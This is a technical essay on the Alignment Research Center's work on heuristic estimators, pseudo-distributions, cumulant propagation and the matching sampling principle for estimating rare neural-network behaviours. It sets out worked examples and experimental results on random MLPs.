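Some network behaviors are too rare to find by sampling. If a network behaves dangerously on one input in a billion, an analyst needs about a billion random inputs to see it happen once. Proving that it never happens is usually infeasible too. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, have looked for a method between sampling and proof, in which an algorithm makes a best guess from the network's weights and revises it when given a new fact. Such guesses can easily contradict one another. The argument for using pseudo-distributions is that they rule out every contradiction up to a certain level of complexity.

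### Heuristic estimators

The idea comes from how mathematicians guess. A random whole number near N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N. Nobody can calculate exactly how often x and x + 2 are both prime, but treating the two events as independent gives an estimate of 1/(ln N)². *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) calls this default the presumption of independence. Further facts can overturn it. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime, and all the known corrections together raise the estimate by about 30%. For x and x + 1 the default fails completely, because one of them is always even.

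A heuristic estimator is an algorithm that takes a mathematical quantity X and a set Π of arguments about it, and returns a best guess, Ẽ(X | Π). It doesn't search for arguments itself, and it returns a default guess if it receives none. For a neural network, X could be the average product of two activations, and an argument could be that both units read from the same unit in the layer below.

Treating gates as independent when they share an input can make an estimate inaccurate. In one small circuit with three random input bits, two AND gates share an input, and each outputs 1 with an estimated probability of 3/8. The final gate outputs 1 when their outputs differ. If the AND gates were independent, this would happen with probability 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%, but the true probability is 25%.

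Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | The estimate of a constant is that constant |
| Linearity | Ẽ(aX + bY \| Π) = a·Ẽ(X \| Π) + b·Ẽ(Y \| Π) |
| Respect for proofs | For any proof that X ≥ 0, there is an argument that keeps the estimate of X at 0 or above, whatever else is in Π |
| Irrelevant arguments | An argument with no bearing on X leaves its estimate alone |
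| Repetition and order | Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | Ẽ(XY \| Π) = Ẽ(X \| Π)·Ẽ(Y \| Π), unless an argument relates X and Y |

They knew of no estimator with all six. Simple candidates fail. For example, suppose an estimator takes the midpoint of whatever range someone can prove for a quantity, and suppose A and B are each 0 or 1 but too complicated to analyze. The estimator then assigns 1/2 to each of AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B). Exactly one of these products equals 1 and the others equal 0, so the estimates should sum to 1, but they sum to 2.

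The list doesn't require each new argument to improve the estimate, because even a correct argument can make it worse. Let A, B and C each be +1 or −1, with no evidence either way, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1 and the proof has moved the estimate in the wrong direction. The six properties therefore describe coherence, which an estimator can have without being accurate on any particular question.

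### From proofs to pseudo-expectations

The first three properties come close to defining a pseudo-expectation. Constants and linearity make the estimates a linear map that sends 1 to 1. If Π also contains a proof that q² ≥ 0 for every polynomial q of degree at most d/2, respect for proofs makes the estimates of these squares non-negative, so the estimates form a degree-d SoS pseudo-expectation. But a heuristic estimator only has to respect the proofs it receives, so it can give a negative estimate for a square if Π has no proof that the square is non-negative.

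Christiano and colleagues wrote that an estimator that respects SoS proofs would be "a major step towards formalizing the presumption of independence in general," because SoS, though a specific proof system, is powerful and flexible. They add in a footnote that a set of moments is realizable if the estimate of every square is non-negative. This is true of the full list of moments of a single real variable, but it can fail with several variables. The goal they set is therefore a pseudo-distribution, since an estimator can respect every low-degree SoS proof and still match no real distribution.

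Their own candidate was cumulant propagation, which works through a circuit one operation at a time, tracks selected cumulants and sets all the others to zero. A cumulant is the part of a joint moment that lower-order moments don't account for, and covariance is the second-order case. According to the paper, cumulant propagation has all the listed properties except respect for proofs.

### A negative variance

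The simplest failure involves three activations X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The analyst knows that X and Y have covariance 0.9, and so do Y and Z, but hasn't calculated the covariance of X and Z. Cumulant propagation fills the gap with 0. Now consider the variance of X − 2Y + Z, where c stands for the missing covariance:

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 1 + 4 + 1 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2c = −1.2 + 2c

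With c = 0, the variance is −1.2. No real quantity has a negative variance, and a calculation that needs a standard deviation next can't continue.

Two squares determine the possible values of c, because the average of a square can't be negative. The average of (X − 1.8Y + Z)² is 2c − 1.24, so c must be at least 0.62. The average of (X − Z)² is 2 − 2c, so c can't exceed 1. Every value from 0.62 to 1 passes the full positivity check, because the determinant of the covariance matrix, (c − 0.62)(1 − c), is never negative in that range.

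Christiano and colleagues suggest choosing a value within this range by maximum entropy, which selects the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. For fixed means and variances, this is a Gaussian, whose entropy rises with the determinant of its covariance matrix. The determinant is largest at c = 0.81, halfway between 0.62 and 1.

| Covariance of X and Z | Variance of X − 2Y + Z | Realizable? |
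|---|---|---|
| 0 (cumulant propagation) | −1.2 | No |
| 0.6 | 0 | No |
| 0.62 | 0.04 | Yes, lowest possible |
| 0.81 (maximum entropy) | 0.42 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.8 | Yes, highest possible |

The value 0.81 is also 0.9 × 0.9. In the maximum-entropy distribution, X and Z are independent given Y, so this guess still relies on independence, but only after accounting for the link through Y. The mathematician Terence Tao had proposed a similar rule for heuristic arguments in number theory, where events are treated as independent relative to whatever explains their known correlation.

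### Why rounding up to zero fails

Replacing any negative estimate of a square with 0 breaks linearity. The six terms that make up the variance of X − 2Y + Z still add up to −1.2, so the estimate for the whole no longer equals the sum of the estimates for its parts. Raising the covariance of X and Z to 0.6 instead brings the sum to 0, but the variance of X − 1.8Y + Z is then still negative, at −0.04.

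Zero is also a strange guess, because it would mean that X + Z equals 2Y on every input. The known covariances rule this out, since the lowest variance they allow is 0.04. Rounding also turns both −1.2 and −1,000 into zero, which discards the information in the original result.

The estimator could instead ignore the evidence that causes problems. Suppose four activations A, B, C and D have mean 0, A and B have covariance 1, and so do C and D. Cumulant propagation estimates the average of ABCD as 1 × 1 = 1. A method that ignored the covariances would multiply the four means and get 0. Christiano and colleagues reject this approach because the covariances are good evidence about the product, and a method that ignores them might have to ignore nearly all evidence.

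### Saving time on covariances

An analyst could avoid the problem by calculating every covariance, but this is slow. A layer with m units has about m²/2 pairs, and calculating all their covariances through a linear layer requires multiplying large matrices. Tracking only about m pairs is faster, but the analyst then has to guess the remaining covariances.

The errors can grow with the number of units. Suppose five activations in a row each have variance 1, and neighbors have covariance 0.9. If every other covariance is set to 0, the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅ is 5 − 8(0.9) = −2.2, which is impossible. For the same alternating sum over 1,000 activations, it would be about −798. Maximum entropy instead gives activations k places apart a covariance of 0.9ᵏ, which makes the variance for five activations about 1.06.

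The maximum-entropy estimate takes time proportional to m for chains like this one, and for tree-shaped patterns in general. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether the method extends to other patterns. They concede that this won't trouble some readers, because a full calculation of covariances takes only polynomial time. Higher moments are a more serious problem.

### When maximum entropy has no answer

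Take a single activation X with mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, while its third and fifth cumulants are 0. A unit like this is close to 0 on most inputs and very large on a few. Cumulant propagation doesn't track the sixth cumulant here, so it uses 0. The standard formulas then give

E[X⁴] = 100 + 3 = 103
E[X⁶] = 15 + 15(100) = 1,515

and the average of (100X − X³)² is

10,000 − 200(103) + 1,515 = −9,085

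The paper gives −8,485 because it uses 100 as the fourth moment, but 100 is the fourth cumulant and the fourth moment is 103. The error doesn't affect the argument, since the result is far below 0 with either value.

The default estimate violates positivity. The average of the square (103X − X³)² is E[X⁶] − 103², which cannot be negative, so the sixth moment must be at least 10,609, about seven times the estimate.

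Maximum entropy doesn't give a best guess this time, because no distribution attains the maximum. Suppose we draw a value from a standard Gaussian but, with a tiny probability ε, replace it with plus or minus the fourth root of 100/ε. If ε is one in a million, the rare values are ±100. They raise the fourth moment to about 103 and the sixth moment to about a million, but hardly change the variance or the entropy. As ε shrinks, the entropy approaches that of the plain Gaussian and the sixth moment goes to infinity.

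Even when a maximum-entropy distribution exists, finding it can take too long. Christiano and colleagues describe six variables for which the analyst knows the joint distribution of every five but not the sixth-order cumulant. A maximum-entropy distribution exists in this case, but they knew of no polynomial-time method for approximating the estimate it gives in larger problems of this kind.

### An estimator made of linear constraints

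Neyman (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, studies a simpler case, the probability that a circuit of logic gates outputs 1 on random input bits. Sampling estimates this probability well unless it is tiny, but doesn't explain it. Suppose a circuit reads three numbers a, b and c and outputs 1 when max(a, b) = max(b, c). Sampling would show that this happens about a third of the time. With an argument, one could explain that it happens whenever b is the largest, and separate those inputs from the ones where a and c happen to be equal. An analyst needs this kind of distinction to tell whether a network is behaving normally for an unusual reason.

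Neyman gives an algorithm with both linearity and respect for proofs. It treats the estimates as unknowns and lists every constraint that the two properties place on them, given the arguments it has received. Linearity produces equations between estimates, and a proof that some quantity is non-negative produces an inequality. These constraints are all linear, so a linear program can find estimates that satisfy them.

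One drawback is that uninformative arguments change the algorithm's estimates, as Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. A toy program, much simpler than Neyman's, illustrates how. Let p be the probability that circuit A outputs 1. The only constraint is 0 ≤ p ≤ 1, and the estimate is the center of gravity of all the solutions, which is 1/2. Now suppose someone supplies a proof that A and an unrelated circuit C are never more likely to both output 1 than A is on its own. This adds an unknown q, the probability that both output 1, with 0 ≤ q ≤ p ≤ 1. The solutions now form a triangle whose center of gravity is at p = 2/3 and q = 1/3. The estimate for A has moved from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the new fact has no bearing on A.

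Like any relaxation with many solutions, this one needs a rule beyond its constraints to choose among them. If that rule depends on the shape of the solution set, anything that changes the shape can change which solution is chosen.

Sherali-Adams is also a linear program over probabilities, but it uses a fixed list of constraints. For 100 on/off units at degree 3, the list covers all eight patterns for each of the 161,700 sets of three units, or about 1.3 million inequalities. Every set of three units then has a genuine distribution. In Neyman's approach, the arguments determine the list. If someone proves that three particular units can't all disagree, the program gains that constraint and doesn't have to check the other 161,699 sets. It can also include a single fact about 50 units, which Sherali-Adams would not enforce directly until degree 50. But it doesn't prevent incoherent estimates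 where nobody has supplied an argument.

Individual SoS proofs can be added to a linear program as linear inequalities. For the triangle of three ±1 variables, (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)² ≥ 0 becomes 3 + 2S ≥ 0, where S is the sum of the three pairwise products. Full degree-2 SoS enforces a similar inequality for every choice of coefficients in the squared sum, which is why it needs a semidefinite program.

Neyman also proves that, unless P = PP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee probability estimates between 0 and 1 for every circuit while keeping linearity and respect for proofs. PP contains problems such as deciding whether a circuit outputs 1 on more than half of its inputs, and few researchers expect a fast method for all of them. Pseudo-distributions involve a similar compromise, since they keep simple quantities within their proper range but may give a negative "probability" to complicated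 ones.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Linearity and respect for proofs allow too many different estimators, so Christiano, Hilton and colleagues looked for a further requirement. They start from the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any error it could predict.

Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit should get an estimate of 4.5, for a total of 90. A calculation showing that the first digit is 5 raises the total to 90.5. The second digit is 4, which brings it back to 90, and after all twenty calculations the estimate reaches the true value, 78. Before each calculation, the estimator should have no idea which way the total will move. In symbols, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, then

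Ẽ( Ẽ(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = Ẽ(Y | Π′)

Genuine conditional expectations always have this property, but it has two weaknesses as a test of heuristic estimators. An algorithm could check for inputs of this special form and return the required answer without reasoning any better on other inputs. The condition also involves the algorithm's estimates of its own output, which makes it hard to use before anyone has the algorithm.

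The paper therefore also tries an objective version. It fixes a probability distribution over problems and requires the estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with certain predictors, such as estimates based on individual arguments. In principle, least-squares regression achieves this by combining several estimates into a weighted sum whose error is uncorrelated with each of them.

Sometimes regression is easy. Neyman considers logical formulas such as

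(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄)

A random assignment satisfies each clause with probability 7/8. If we choose at random which variables have a "not" in front, the average probability that both clauses hold is (7/8)² = 49/64. One argument notes that x₁ appears once with "not" and once without, which lowers the estimate to 48/64. Another notes that x₂ appears the same way both times, which raises it to 50/64. The two facts are statistically unrelated, so regression adds both corrections and returns 49/64. (The true probability is 48/64.)

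### The cost of merging arguments

Merging becomes hard when arguments overlap. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues study the average product of n Gaussian variables with mean 0. By a classical theorem, this average is a sum with one term for each way to divide the variables into pairs, and each term is the product of the pairs' covariances. The number of pairings grows from three for four variables to 654,729,075 for 20.

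An argument can add up some of the pairings, and a clever one can add up exponentially many in a short calculation. Suppose that two arguments each cover s pairings and have k in common. When the covariances are random and independent, regression multiplies each partial sum by s/(s + k). If the arguments share no pairings, this weight is 1, so the merged estimate is the sum of the two partial sums. The weight is 1/2 if they cover the same pairings, although any two weights that add up to 1 would then give the right answer.

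So an accurate linear merge requires knowing k. The paper proves that calculating k is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. The proof constructs two sets of pairings from a logical formula. One has a pairing for each assignment of true and false to the variables, and the other has pairings that satisfy every clause. The pairings that belong to both sets correspond exactly to the formula's solutions.

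This rules out efficient linear merges unless such counting is easy. The paper only conjectures that other kinds of accurate merge are also intractable. It also gives a sampling method for approximate merges, but the method can take exponential time when the arguments are nearly identical.

The problem of negative estimates also arises in a second test case, the permanent of a matrix. The permanent of an n × n matrix is the sum of n! products, each of which takes one entry from every row and every column, so it can't be negative if no entry is negative. Presuming different kinds of independence gives three natural estimates, which use the row sums, the column sums and the total of all the entries. Regression merges all three accurately, but the result can be negative. For a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s, the row and column estimates are 0 and the total-sum estimate is slightly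 positive, but regression gives the total-sum estimate a negative weight, so the merged estimate is about −0.0025.

Multiplying the row and column estimates and dividing by the total-sum estimate avoids this, because the result is never negative for such matrices when it is defined. This estimate has a natural justification, but it fails the accuracy test. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues conclude that their accuracy conditions are the wrong way to make the principle precise. They also object that the choice of distribution over problems is arbitrary.

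Partial sums can go wrong even without regression. The triangle's covariance matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and −1/2 everywhere else, has permanent 3/2. Adding only the two products with no diagonal entries would give an estimate of −1/4. Christiano, Neyman and Xu had already noted that partial sums can be negative for positive semidefinite matrices like this one, even though a sum-of-squares proof shows that the permanent of such a matrix is never negative.

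### Modeling activations layer by layer

After these setbacks, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues propose viewing heuristic arguments instead as models of the distribution of a network's activations. An analyst could fit a Gaussian to each layer in turn and use the fitted models to answer questions about the network. They expect that Gaussians would be too simple and that a richer family of models would be needed. The models would be trained to be consistent between neighboring layers and to explain the behavior in question, with a loss term for each goal. The paper leaves open which family and which loss to use. ARC has since reported methods that estimate some kinds of averages from a problem's structure and can compete with sampling.

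The proposal doesn't mention pseudo-distributions, and apparently no published work fits an SoS pseudo-distribution to a trained network as a model of belief. An analyst who tracks all the means and covariances and nothing else would have no need for one, because some Gaussian already matches them. A pseudo-distribution could be more useful at the nonlinear steps between layers.

A rectified linear unit with input z has an output y that is never negative. If z is a standard Gaussian, then y has a mean of about 0.40 and its square has a mean of 0.5. A Gaussian fitted to these two numbers gives y about a 25% probability of being negative. A consistency penalty could reduce that probability, but no Gaussian with positive variance can make it zero.

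A pseudo-expectation can include the unit's rule as a constraint. The rule implies y(y − z) = 0, so y² and yz must have the same average, s. Suppose the analyst knows only that z has mean 0 and variance 1, and let m be the mean of y. Then

Ẽ[(y − sz − m)²] = s − s² − m² ≥ 0

and since s − s² is never more than 1/4, m is at most 1/2. This bound is exact, because y has mean 1/2 when z is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The consistency between the two layers is now a condition that the model must meet, at least as far as degree-2 proofs can test it.

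The same approach would detect conflicts in a sparse model. If an analyst fixed the missing covariance in the first example at 0, a solver would find that no degree-2 pseudo-distribution fits, and it could return the square of X − 1.8Y + Z as the reason. The analyst would then know which covariances to recalculate. A heuristic estimator would detect the conflict only if someone supplied a proof about a suitable square.

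Computation limits how many of the constraints can be enforced. For a layer of 4,096 units, a degree-2 moment matrix has 4,097 rows. At degree 4 it has about 8.4 million rows and 70 trillion entries. The ARC work aimed to do better than tracking even all the covariances. A practical version would have to enforce only a selection of the constraints, as Neyman's linear program does.

Pseudo-distributions also don't solve the merging problem. Proofs are easy to merge, because each adds constraints and the solver looks for a solution that satisfies all of them. But a partial sum over some of the pairings doesn't prove any inequality about the total, so a relaxation has no way to include it, even though a good estimator should use it as evidence.

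The SoS checks also don't supply the guess itself. One way to choose it is to take the moment matrix with the largest determinant. For the missing covariance, this gives the maximum-entropy answer, 0.81. The method gives no answer for the activation with a fourth cumulant of 100, because the determinant grows without limit as the sixth moment rises, and the checks require that moment to be at least 10,609 but set no upper limit.

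## The case for accurate estimates that fit no distribution

An analyst who wants to know how often a network misbehaves may judge an estimate only by its accuracy for a given amount of computation. By that standard, a method that is off by 1% is more useful than one that gives perfectly consistent answers that are off by 50%, even if the first method's intermediate numbers fit no distribution.

Accurate estimates are guaranteed to have some coherence. If an analyst's estimates for the triangle's three pairwise products are each within 0.01 of the truth, their sum is at least −1.03, because the true sum is never below −1. But a coherent model can be inaccurate. For example, three independent fair coins are a coherent model of any three on/off units, even when the model's estimates are far from the truth.

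### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had been looking for estimators that work from a network's structure, but it had no benchmark for deciding when one was good enough. In 2025, it adopted random sampling as its benchmark, which it proposed in *Competing with sampling*.

The motivating problem is estimating the probability of rare catastrophes. Suppose a detector flags an output only when three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If an analyst knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the three probabilities to get 10⁻¹⁸, and about three million samples are enough to estimate those probabilities. Without that knowledge, seeing a single flagged output would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

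Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network, or of any other computation, with parameters θ. Here x is a random input and c is a random "context" that sets the question. The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, and for all parameters θ there is an explanation π of length O(|θ|), such that for every ε > 0:

1. G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²).
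2. E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].
3. G is mechanistic.

Running 1/ε² random inputs through the network takes the time allowed by the first condition and gives the error allowed by the second, so together the conditions require G to do at least as well as sampling. The explanation can't simply contain the answer, because it would need a different answer for each context c.

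"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. Roughly, G must work from the structure of the computation and must not extrapolate from inputs it has tried to those it hasn't. Suppose G estimates a network's average output as 0 from a simple argument, then tries 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate the average as 1, but a mechanistic estimator would return 100/2ⁿ unless π contained an explanation of why the output is always 1.

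ARC aims only to match sampling because some behavior has no structure to exploit. For example, a circuit with 100 input bits might depend on only the first ten, with no pattern to how the output varies with them. An estimator with time for 512 tests can check half of the 1,024 settings of those bits and guess 50% for the rest. Its expected squared error is about a quarter of what 512 random samples would give, which is a modest improvement.

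ARC also conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always beat sampling by a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, report that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The speedup exists for some problems, including random logical formulas. The original principle remains open.

None of the three conditions mentions linearity or respect for proofs, which were central to ARC's 2022 list of desirable properties. An estimator could satisfy the principle while using intermediate numbers that no distribution could produce, as ARC's most successful estimator does.

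### Cumulant propagation on a small network

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. Both variances are 1, and every other cumulant of the inputs is 0.

A linear layer computes z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂. Cumulant propagation is exact for linear layers, so it gives the correct variance of z₂, 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and the correct covariance with z₁, 0.6.

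Next, each unit applies a rectified linear function, y = max(z, 0). The mean of each y is 0.399 and its variance is 0.341, both from one-dimensional Gaussian integrals. The covariance is an infinite series:

Cov(y₁, y₂) = a₁²·(0.6) + a₂²·(0.6)²/2! + a₃²·(0.6)³/3! + …

where aₖ is the average kth derivative of the function over a standard Gaussian. The slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so a₁ = 1/2. Keeping only the first term gives a covariance of 0.15, while the true value is 0.180.

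A second linear layer computes w = y₁ − y₂, with mean 0 and an estimated variance of 0.341 + 0.341 − 2(0.15) = 0.382. The network's output is max(w, 0). If w were Gaussian with this variance, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.382 = 0.246. The true average is 0.178, and tracking more information brings the estimate closer:

| What the calculation uses | Estimated average output |
|---|---|
| Variances and the first term of the covariance | 0.246 |
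| Variances and the exact covariance | 0.227 |
| The same, plus a first correction for the fourth cumulant of w | 0.206 |
| Exact answer | 0.178 |

(The third cumulant of w is 0 by symmetry.)

The errors are large because w combines only two activations. In a wide random network, each unit sums hundreds of activations, and the central limit theorem makes the total nearly Gaussian. Covariances between different units also shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the width, so the later terms of the series soon become negligible.

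A unit's own variance doesn't shrink with width, so applying the one-term shortcut to it would give 0.25 instead of 0.341 at any width. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates such repeated-unit terms separately. It also adds one summary number from the next order up when the highest order tracked is odd. When both adjustments were removed, the error stopped falling as networks got wider.

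### Marcinkiewicz's theorem

If the algorithm tracks only means and covariances, its estimates for each layer still fit a Gaussian. After a nonlinearity, the new covariance matrix is a rescaled copy of the old one with a non-negative amount added to each diagonal entry, so it can't acquire a negative eigenvalue. The negative variances in the previous section arose because some covariances were missing, whereas here the algorithm tracks them all.

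A theorem of Józef Marcinkiewicz implies that a distribution with only finitely many non-zero cumulants must be Gaussian or constant, so all its cumulants beyond the second order are 0. If a calculation keeps a non-zero third or fourth cumulant and sets all later ones to 0, no distribution has the resulting cumulants.

The third-order case has a short proof. Let K(t) be the logarithm of E[e^(tX)], so that

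K(t) = κ₁t + κ₂t²/2 + κ₃t³/6 + …

where κₖ is the kth cumulant of X. The second derivative K″(t) is the variance X would have if we reweighted every outcome in proportion to e^(tX), so it can't be negative. Suppose the variance is 1, the third cumulant is 0.5, and all later cumulants are 0. Then K″(t) = 1 + 0.5t, which is negative whenever t is below −2. (A positive fourth cumulant needs a longer argument.) For a layer with many units, the theorem applies to weighted sums of them, and some weighted sum reveals any non-zero joint cumulant at the highest order.

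Such a truncation need not be a pseudo-distribution either. In the example just given, with mean 0, the first eight moments are 0, 1, 0.5, 3, 5, 17.5, 52.5 and 175. They pass the SoS checks at degrees 2, 4 and 6, but at degree 8 the square of

q = X⁴ − 5X³ + 2X² + 9X − 2.5

averages −17.75. With a larger third cumulant the failure comes sooner. At variance 1, anything above √2 in size fails at degree 4. The output of a single rectified linear unit with a standard Gaussian input has a third cumulant of about 1.64 once we rescale its variance to 1, so cutting off its cumulants after the third order fails at degree 4.

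Cumulant estimates that fit no distribution can still be harmless. For a single variable with positive variance, some distribution has the first three cumulants, and only the zeros assigned to the higher ones are wrong. In a wide random network, the third cumulants before each nonlinearity are also small, shrinking roughly in proportion to 1/n. At any fixed degree, a small enough third cumulant passes the SoS checks, so the contradiction appears only in higher-degree moments, which depend on rare, extreme values.

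### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate linear layers with simple nonlinearities. They drew the weights at random and estimated each network's average output over Gaussian inputs. If their algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ, where n is the network's width. Moving from K = 2 to K = 3 means the tracked cumulants no longer match a genuine Gaussian, but it reduces the error by about a factor of n in a wide enough network.

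For a network of width n and fixed depth, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a squared error of ε². The best version of the researchers' algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², provided that ε² is at most of order 1/n². The proof covers polynomial activation functions. For rectified linear units, the evidence comes from experiments on networks of width 4 to 256 with 2 to 12 hidden layers. The exact answers for these networks are unknown, so the researchers used about 17 billion samples as the reference.

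At width 256, the best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four, using the same number of arithmetic operations. With eight hidden layers, they fell behind sampling once K reached 4. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse. Incoherence may contribute, but a truncated series can also fail because narrow layers are far from Gaussian.

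These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In actual running time the algorithm often loses, because the researchers' code handles some steps inefficiently.

Depth is the more serious limit. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, whereas sampling error doesn't grow with depth. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that its methods "break down as the depth grows." In June 2026 it opened a public contest to improve on them, with a warm-up round at width 256 and eight hidden layers.

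The contest's first full phase used width 256 and 32 layers, so L/n was 1/8, eight times the value in the four-layer experiments. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best entries tended to be variations of sampling. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, one entrant's write-up, describes putting most of the effort into analytic methods before switching to an improved form of sampling, which did 2.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference for the same computation. For the second phase, which closed in October, the organizers returned L/n to 1/64 by choosing width 1,024 and 16 layers, to make cumulant methods more competitive.

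The contest results are evidence against cumulant propagation in deep networks, but they aren't evidence for coherence. If the standard is accuracy per unit of computation, sampling is a good method wherever it is more accurate for the same amount of computation. The averages from a batch of samples are also automatically coherent, because the batch is itself a distribution that has exactly those averages.

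### Rare events

ARC's work on rare events began with language models. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, 2024) studies outputs that small transformers produce with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities with about four billion samples, then limited each method to about 65,000 runs of the model. In that many runs, plain sampling usually never produces the chosen output.

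Importance sampling and activation extrapolation are two kinds of method for estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and estimates the probability from the tail. When researchers compared the two, importance sampling did better, and both beat plain sampling. The talk *Low probability estimation* describes how the team then moved to simpler models with random weights and developed the matching sampling principle.

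The 2026 work revisited the problem with random networks of width 256, where the event was a final unit's input exceeding 3. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, cumulant propagation with K = 3 had a relative error under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. It remained more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about one in 50 million.

Comparing two of those alternatives directly tests whether fitting a genuine distribution helps. Both use samples to measure statistics of the final unit's input. One fits a Gaussian to the mean and variance, and the other also uses the third cumulant. The one using the third cumulant was more accurate for events too rare to appear in the samples, even though no distribution fits its description.

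If the input has mean 0 and variance 1, a Gaussian approximation gives it a 0.135% chance of exceeding 3. A third cumulant of κ₃ changes this estimate by about 0.59κ₃ percentage points, so a κ₃ of 0.1 raises it to 0.194%. But the same formula gives −0.042% when κ₃ is −0.3. The analyst can replace a negative final answer with 0, which always brings it closer to the truth. The estimate is then no longer linear, but this matters only if further calculations use it.

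### What coherence would cost

Replacing a negative probability with 0 illustrates a general argument for coherence. The averages that genuine distributions can produce form a convex set, which contains the true averages. If a list of estimates falls outside this set, moving it to the nearest point in the set reduces the total squared error, whatever the truth is. The set of averages that pass low-degree SoS checks also contains the true averages, so moving estimates from outside that set to the nearest pseudo-distribution's averages reduces the error too.

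In the triangle, suppose an analyst estimates each pairwise product as −0.6. The nearest set of averages that passes degree-2 SoS has −0.5 for each pair, and moving to it reduces the total squared error by at least 3 × 0.1² = 0.03. The nearest averages that an actual distribution can have are −1/3 each, and moving to them reduces the error by at least 0.21. Someone who cares only about accuracy should therefore accept any repair that is easy enough to compute.

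Whether it is cheap depends on the degree. For the layer of 4,096 units in the previous section, the moment matrix has 4,097 rows at degree 2 and about 8.4 million at degree 4. Testing a matrix with N rows for negative eigenvalues takes about N³/3 operations by a standard method. The figures for cumulant propagation below use the leading terms of Wu and colleagues' operation counts, for a network with four hidden layers of 4,096 units:

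| Calculation | Approximate operations |
|---|---|
| One random input through the network | 2 × 10⁸ |
| One degree-2 check of one layer | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| Cumulant propagation, K = 2 | 2 × 10¹² |
| Cumulant propagation, K = 3 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Cumulant propagation, K = 4 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| One degree-4 check of one layer | 2 × 10²⁰ |

A degree-2 check is computationally feasible, but covariance propagation of this kind already passes it. One degree-4 check of one layer takes over 1,000 times as much computation as propagating fourth-order cumulants through the whole network. With the computation needed for that check, an analyst could run the network on more than a trillion random inputs and estimate the average output to within about a millionth of the output's standard deviation. Finding the nearest pseudo-distribution would take many such checks.

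The comparison is somewhat unfair to SoS because it assumes a full matrix. Wu and colleagues reduced the computation their method needs by storing cumulants in a compressed form, and someone might find a similar compression for moment matrices or enforce only the checks most likely to matter. Until then, coherence beyond degree 2 has to be weighed against less demanding uses of the same computation.

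### The objection from trained networks

Cumulant propagation works on networks with random weights because their activations are close to Gaussian before each nonlinearity. Deployed networks are trained, and training can destroy this property.

As an extreme case, suppose that ten units each output +1 or −1, and training makes the tenth equal to the product of the other nine. Any nine of the units behave like independent coin flips, so every joint cumulant of two to nine different units is 0, but the joint cumulant of all ten is 1. An algorithm that ignores cumulants above the fourth order estimates the average product of all ten as 0. Sampling gives the correct value of 1, because the product is 1 on every sample.

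There are signs that the estimates already work less well early in training. Wu and colleagues used them to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with samples, perhaps because the estimates are guaranteed to be accurate only for random weights.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes supplying the learned structure as advice. In the ten-unit example, one line stating the rule would be enough. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the plan to a proof by induction. Random networks are the base case, and the inductive step would update the advice after each training step to specify which higher-order cumulants the algorithm should track. Under a version of the matching sampling principle that makes this precise, every training algorithm has an explaining algorithm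 that takes at most a constant factor more time and produces adequate advice π.

This advice need not be a proof. If a training process tried many sets of weights and kept one whose average output was high by luck, the explanation can state that fact, and the estimator may use it without proof. An SoS relaxation could use the statement only as a constraint, and a false constraint could exclude the truth.

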